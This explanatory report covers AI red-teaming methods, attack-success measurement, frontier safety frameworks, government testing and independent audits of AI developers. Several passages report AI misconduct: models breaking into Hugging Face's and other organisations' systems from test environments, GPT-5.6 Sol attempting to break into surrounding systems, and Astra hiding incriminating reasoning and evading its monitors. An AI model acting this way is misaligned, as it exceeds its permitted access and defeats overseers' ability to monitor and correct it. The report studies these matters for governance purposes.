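Two reviews from November 2026 show how much the details of a red-teaming exercise can affect its results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. The instructions differed in 13 respects, such as length, the range of risks and whether they defined harm. Some told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Two teams testing the same system for the same kind of harm could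 have instructions with almost nothing in common.

To measure the effect, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three types of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five other models, for 22,500 attempts in total. Attacks succeeded more often with the broadest and the most specific instructions than with those in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions defined harm. The result for level of detail is more reliable than the other two because the researchers varied it directly, whereas the examples and definitions came from the five original texts, which also differed in other ways.

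Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the software that evaluated the responses.

The team then gave the same responses from two older Meta models to eight automated judges. These are the success rates for one type of attack, according to a human annotator and two of the judges:

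| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 3 safer than Llama 2, although that difference could be due to chance. OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 2 safer, and the human annotator found little difference. HarmBench missed many of Llama 3's harmful answers, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged dozens of answers in which Llama 3 had refused to help, apparently because the refusals mentioned things like bombs.

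The success rate from a single judge can vary widely with the cut-off. When one judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The human labels aren't definitive either, since they came from one person. Readers can learn little from a success rate if the developer doesn't name the judge and the cut-off.

### Whether "red-teaming" can mean anything

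Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that offering red-teaming as an answer to every concern about AI "verges on security theater", a show of safety that reassures regulators without solving the problem. The term covers many kinds of work. *Organization Matters* excluded two people who red-teamed AI in textile factories, where the risk was substandard cloth. Scale AI's guide to red-teaming reports how often different models misbehaved on 1,849 prompts about cyberattacks, a test close to a benchmark.

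All six exercises in the 2024 review found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to cancel a release. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an internal team may have too many conflicts of interest to recommend cancelling a release, while an external team has no power to do it. The exercises may still have changed developers' decisions, since a developer can fix a problem before launch instead of cancelling. Some of these developers did take steps to reduce the harm, but outsiders can't tell how well those steps worked.

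Defenders of a loose definition reply that new models fail in new ways, so a tester who has to follow a script will miss failures that its writers didn't anticipate. The 2024 review supports this argument, because in all six exercises red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

The 2026 experiment is weaker evidence. Attacks succeeded more often with broad instructions than with moderately specific ones, but the success rate doesn't show whether those attacks revealed anything new. A tester can raise the rate by repeating one easy trick, much as some crowd testers did in the earlier exercises.

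Because red-teaming needs open-ended search, it makes sense to let testers choose their own attacks, but not to leave everything else undefined. A standard could require developers to report who the testers were, how long they had, what access they got, which risks they left out and whether the fixes worked. Feffer and colleagues published a list of such questions in 2024. Their 2026 review found that some reports included full instructions, while others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Some researchers withheld theirs to prevent misuse. That is reasonable for instructions that would help an attacker, but it doesn't explain why a developer would leave out the number of testers or their hours.

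## Frontier safety frameworks and tests for dangerous capabilities

In a frontier safety framework, a frontier developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The aim is to decide on the response in advance, because if a red team discovers that a model can break into well-defended computers, its report doesn't determine what the developer does next. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. Eleven other companies had followed by March 2025, and California has required the largest developers to have one since January 2026.

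### How an if-then commitment works

Each commitment has three parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, and a safeguard required once a model reaches the threshold. Suppose a company decides that a model able to guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent would be too dangerous to release without safeguards. It tests each new model for that ability. Before releasing a model that has it, the company must make the model reliably refuse such requests and protect it from thieves who could remove the refusals.

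This structure suits risks that don't exist yet. Anthropic (2026) explains that its first policy described the safeguards for the next models in detail but left those for later generations largely undefined, because the company hoped to fill them in once it knew more. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea in 2023 with METR (a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities), argues that the structure was also meant to give companies a reason to build protections quickly, since their own policies would say they couldn't safely train better models without them.

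OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas. It covers only severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
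| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

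Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs security controls during development. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also put safeguards against misuse in place before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards even for a model it never plans to release. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version didn't specify these safeguards. That version required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them.

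OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A group of its leaders makes recommendations, which senior management can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

### How OpenAI applied its threshold to Astra

The first Critical case came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that settled the question by 1 September.

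Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra escaped from the browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

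OpenAI concluded that it needed to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking unauthorised actions of its own. In tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Software also monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work requires.

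The threshold seems to have changed OpenAI's decisions. After 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. But the framework doesn't explain all of the delay, because a two-week pause in training followed a separate incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI might have tightened its security after that incident even without a written threshold.

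Whether OpenAI halted development is also debatable. It paused many projects but continued smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before announcing that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI didn't clearly break its own rule, because by then it had judged its new safeguards sufficient, but no outsider had to agree with that judgment.

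OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a weakness in the monitoring of Astra. The model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. But Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most tests of whether it respected restrictions. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of attempts and Astra in none.

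### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR, then called ARC Evals, described the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted adopting such a policy to be a reliable sign that a developer would notice when further scaling became too dangerous and would respond appropriately. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the developer kept its commitments. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

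At the Seoul summit that month, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the 12 companies that had published a framework by March 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (in draft) and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records six signatories that still had no framework in late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

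So 60% of the signatories did what they had promised, at least as far as publishing a document. The share among all frontier developers was lower because some important ones, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had never signed.

The frameworks themselves were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12, and the median was only about 18%. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to tell later whether it had kept its word. Most companies could have improved a great deal by adopting existing practices, since one that copied the best of them on every point would have scored 54%.

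### How the practice became law

The safety and security chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to write a framework that defines levels of risk and what they will do at each one, and to send the Commission a report on each model. The AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign the code. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

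California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency.

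SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework. They must explain how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, according to a bill summary on Plural, a legislation tracker. They must also publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

In the law's opening findings, legislators acknowledged that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but added that not all of them were reporting enough. This is unusually direct evidence that developers adopted the frameworks before the law passed. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters. Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and three others, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended.

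New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their frameworks. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, but doesn't set a capability threshold or require the developer to stop at one. The developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The largest companies have also separated their legal duties from their voluntary promises. OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework, with its rule about halting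 development, as a separate document, which includes practices the law doesn't require. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too. A company that breaks a promise in its voluntary policy may therefore not have broken the law.

The EU code affects which risks a company has to consider. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and chose to address it through other policies (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). But the code requires signatories to assess four risks, including the closely related risk of harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's compliance framework covers it.

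### Which commitments companies loosened

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes OpenAI's main change.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after one round finished three days late |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
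| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its new security standard to protect models against sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaced its promise to keep risks acceptable regardless of competitors with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry |

Most of these changes left the capability thresholds unchanged but weakened what the company has to do when a model reaches one. The last change is the most important. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the measures every developer should take at each threshold, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a highly capable model in some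 circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace. It also doubts that any company could provide the strongest protections alone, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The tests were also less decisive than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies are so slow that better models exist before they finish.

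These serious difficulties also weaken the case for the original idea. A promise to stop matters most when a company has much to lose by stopping and the evidence is disputed, and the new policy lets the company continue in many such cases. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow, and welcomed the regular risk reports the new policy introduced. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

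The Astra case partly counters Anthropic's argument, since OpenAI slowed down on its own and still released the model within a month. But it is little evidence of whether a company could sustain a year-long pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in the same weeks Anthropic said its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The article also notes that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. OpenAI has since been rewriting its framework, so its thresholds may change.

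The earlier policies had some effect. Anthropic says its own policy pushed it to build software that blocks dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and it began using that software in May 2025. This is the company's own account, though outsiders can see the safeguards in the product.

### Testing by governments

Governments began testing models while companies were writing their frameworks. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US body now called CAISI that let it examine major models before and after release. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with few or no safeguards.

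The announcement doesn't break the 40 down by company or model, or mention any release that changed because of the testing. It is good evidence that the testing is routine, but it doesn't show how much the testing matters.

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the institute's tests of Astra's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and of how easily people can monitor it. The card also covers alignment tests by Apollo Research, a private evaluator.

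President Trump tried to make the American arrangements more formal with an executive order on 2 June 2026, which asks companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Officials had 60 days to write the testing framework and define which models it covers.

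The White House then decided not to publish the framework. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only the companies that might take part would see the details. Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Some secrecy about test questions is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn from the questions. It is harder to see why the public can't know which models qualify or what happens after a bad result.

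The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, but the government has other powers. Forlini also reports that in June it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market, and worked with the company on security before they became available again. CAISI has not reported such a clear effect on a release from its voluntary tests.

### Time horizons and STREAM

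Most frameworks let developers choose their tests, so it matters which published methods they use. Two proposals from 2025 are useful to compare: a measurement that METR carries out itself and a standard for how developers should report their tests.

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR timed people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model succeeds is

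1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model then succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do an hour's work.

METR estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, at about 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Developers soon included the measure in their documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 in August 2025 included METR's estimate of two hours and 17 minutes. METR cited this estimate in arguing that the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research or escape human control.

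STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed the same month, is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. If a system card reported that a model scored 45% on a virology test, the developer following STREAM would also explain which threat the test relates to, who wrote and graded the questions, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, how human experts scored, and what result would have changed its conclusion. The proposal includes a three-page template and drew on advice from 23 experts, some at frontier developers.

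There is little public evidence that developers follow STREAM. One likely reason is that developers have to do the extra work themselves and may expose weaknesses in their own tests. By contrast, METR does most of the work of measuring time horizons, and companies get a single number they can quote and compare with their rivals'. Some details of biological tests could also help an attacker, so developers have a legitimate reason to withhold part of what they would report under STREAM.

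But a popular measure doesn't automatically become a safety threshold. Anthropic's first policy came close to making it one, with a test based on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Its current threshold for automated research is instead met if models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Those conditions are closer to the danger that worries Anthropic, but METR couldn't check them from outside by running a set of tasks.

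## Independent audits of frontier developers

Frontier developers usually decide for themselves whether they have kept their own safety rules. In an independent audit, an outsider checks. For years such audits were mostly a proposal. In July 2026 Illinois's governor signed a law that requires yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and in December six companies promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month.

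### Internal audits and the case for outsiders

In January 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. It describes an audit that a company can carry out on its own system before launch, in five stages:

- Scoping: the auditors review what the system is for and whom it might harm.
- Mapping: they work out who is building the system and who has a stake in it, and interview the staff involved.
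- Artifact collection: they gather the project's documents, including any model card or datasheet.
- Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the company's stated principles and draw up a plan to reduce the risks. The company may decide not to launch.

Employees can see code, data and early designs that outsiders rarely can, and they can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. But they work for the company they are auditing, which decides whether to act on their report. A company could complete all five stages of the procedure without leaving a public record, so it is hard to tell how many companies have used it.

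Other researchers wanted outsiders to do the audits. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, 2022) compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits were unlikely to hold AI developers to account without well-designed institutions around them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors who can only send prompts and read the answers will miss problems they could find by examining the model itself and how the company trained it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith.

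### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the fullest proposal, which calls for auditors to examine whole companies from the inside. Its nearly 50 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models, so some authors could gain work if developers adopted it.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how far to trust an audit's conclusions.

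| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Yes |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
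| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | The full inner workings of every model, and any other area of concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance, closely enough to detect active deception | Not yet |

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. At AAL-1, the auditor would send its own requests to the model, with the filters on and off. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the developer's tests, check that the model on sale is the one the developer tested, and ask who approved the launch. At AAL-4, the auditor would look for signs that the developer had faked its records or was hiding another model.

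Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Audits at these levels are the ones feasible today. They can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch fraud, so they can't fully reassure someone who suspects a developer of lying.

The paper calls for auditing the whole company because an accurate finding about one product can still mislead. An auditor might approve the public chatbot while the company runs an unreleased model with fewer safeguards internally. The developer might change a filter the week after the audit. It might also protect its product well but leave its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) poorly secured, so a thief could run the model without safeguards.

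### Lessons from accounting

Financial auditors routinely read companies' confidential records, so trade secrets need not prevent AI audits. But financial auditing has also failed seriously in the past. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

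That problem could be worse in frontier AI because auditors would have so few potential clients. An auditor with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left over a report it disliked. The paper therefore calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies they examine. It also proposes a body to oversee auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one the United States set up for accountants after Enron.

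Accounting also has what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". Much of the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less than that. A company with an AAL-1 report could easily benefit from the same confusion, which is one reason to print the level on the report.

Whether private firms should do this work is disputed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes one proposed framework and points out that its private assessors would have to start from scratch. It suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues reply that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that private auditors under public supervision would avoid giving one institution too much power over AI.

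The small number of developers weakens the argument about hiring, since a government would need far fewer experts to audit them than it needs to inspect food factories. The argument about power seems stronger. The American government isn't a disinterested examiner either, because it buys AI from these companies and has used export controls against Anthropic's models.

### Why so few audits took place

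According to Brundage and colleagues, nobody had carried out a frontier audit that fully met their definition by December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few had more, usually under confidential contracts that let the developer influence the timing, scope and what the evaluator could publish. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

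Access is an obstacle to independent audits because auditors would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, and every extra person with access adds some risk.

Legal liability can also encourage or discourage audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can help a developer show in court that it took reasonable care. But a report that lists dangerous weaknesses would help the other side, just as a low impact ratio could help a rejected job applicant in New York. The developers with the most problems therefore have the least reason to commission an audit.

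There were also few qualified auditors and no agreed criteria for them to apply. Each problem helps prolong the other, because firms won't train auditors for work that nobody has defined or ordered, and lawmakers hesitate to require audits that nobody can perform. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice asks developers to use independent outside evaluators, but one of its exceptions excuses a developer that searched early and found nobody qualified.

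Audits cost money and take staff time. If only careful developers pay for them, less careful rivals gain an advantage, which is an argument for making audits compulsory.

### State laws and bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, doesn't require audits.

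California legislators then tried less direct methods. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers would have had a reason to volunteer, because certification offered some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This could have eased the liability problem. However, the Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm, without any blanket exemption, as the backstop for a developer's other duties. If certificates were easy to get, SB 813 could have weakened that backstop without making models safer.

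The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct, but it would not have required developers to hire an auditor. Virginia legislators also considered outside verification, in HB 797.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, so there is no compliance to measure yet. The delay gives auditors time to train and hire, but also gives developers time to lobby for changes, as companies facing Colorado's AI law did before its assessments were due to start.

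### The incidents of summer 2026

Security failures did more than any paper to make audits urgent. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

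These incidents happened during testing, so an audit of the products on sale could have missed the conditions that caused them. That supports the argument for auditing whole companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes further support, a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor who could interview staff in private might have heard those concerns, but hearing them would not have given the auditor the power to make OpenAI act.

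In September the heads of several companies called for outside organisations to "embed" evaluators, meaning that the evaluators would work inside the developers. An open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and many people who evaluate models for a living. They welcomed the idea and set five conditions:

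- Independence: developers don't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay doesn't depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- Variety: each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Transparency: evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, methods and terms of access. The developer can ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
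- Protection: the developer can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions by suing them or cutting off their funding.
- Access: evaluators see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff one to one.

The independence condition lets a developer pay for its own evaluation, so the accountants' problem remains in part. But a firm that earns significant sums from the developer for other work, such as consulting, would have to give up either that work or the evaluation. This could rule out some of the large firms with the most auditing experience.

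The access condition is the hardest for a developer to accept, because giving evaluators the same view as senior employees would let them see unreleased models and private research. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters of the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets out terms of this kind. All three are evaluators, but the standard depends on developers accepting its terms.

### The White House accord

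On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both have published frontier safety frameworks and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called for embedded evaluators that month.

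The accord commits each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
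- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Under the third layer, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether those controls are adequate. If a company's only control were a filter meant to block 20 forbidden words, and it blocked all 20, the auditor could truthfully report that the filter worked.

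The four layers also keep the results inside the company. The auditor reports to a board committee, and the company does not have to publish even a summary, so a regulator, customer or rival could not tell a thorough audit from a quick one.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", although the accord requires this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formal approval for the industry to regulate itself. Amodei called it only "a start", and the text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

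The original accord had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials met the six companies and announced several deadlines, according to a White House statement cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for its controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

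The order of these dates is strange, because a company could hire its auditor a month before settling the standards that the auditor would check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. All six companies could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing contracts on 31 December, even if no audit had taken place.

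### Who counts as an auditor

Professional auditors mainly object that the accord doesn't define the auditor's job. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that it doesn't establish who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could give a team of security researchers six months and full access, and another could keep the same promise by paying a consultancy to read its policies for a week. Desai also warns about firms that review controls they helped to design, and about narrow reports that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

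She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter qualifications would probably bring her firm business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another professional auditor, acknowledges that interest. It argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest, but they describe a real danger. If nobody sets a minimum standard and the client chooses the auditor, the client can choose the cheapest one or the one least likely to object.

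New York City's audits of hiring tools suggest that defining independence isn't enough to make audits reliable. The city's law includes a definition and has an agency to enforce it, yet many of the published audits were incomplete or wrong. The accord doesn't define independence and has no agency to check compliance.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two professions. Desai explains that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test a company's controls and evidence. She thinks both are necessary and neither is automatically qualified to assess everything. Her proposed reforms and the evaluators' letter both address conflicts of interest and clear reporting, but she puts more weight on accreditation and quality reviews, while the letter puts more on access and the freedom to publish. A company could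 satisfy the accord without following either set of recommendations.

### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

Hiring an auditor helps only if the developer responds to the report. The best evidence on this comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. Most of these are narrower than audits, but the same question applies of whether developers act on them.

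The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. The researchers judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk and looked for a public response to each.

The researchers found no adequate response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific measure in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to announce it publicly and credit the outside finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those involved binding action.

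The 86% measures the lack of a public response, and a company could act without announcing it. It might fix a security flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers. It might already know about the problem from its own tests and see no reason to credit anyone else. It might also replace the model with a newer one that doesn't have the fault, or fix the fault under a contract that keeps the evaluation confidential. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found problems that developers corrected before release, so unpublicised co-operation can work.

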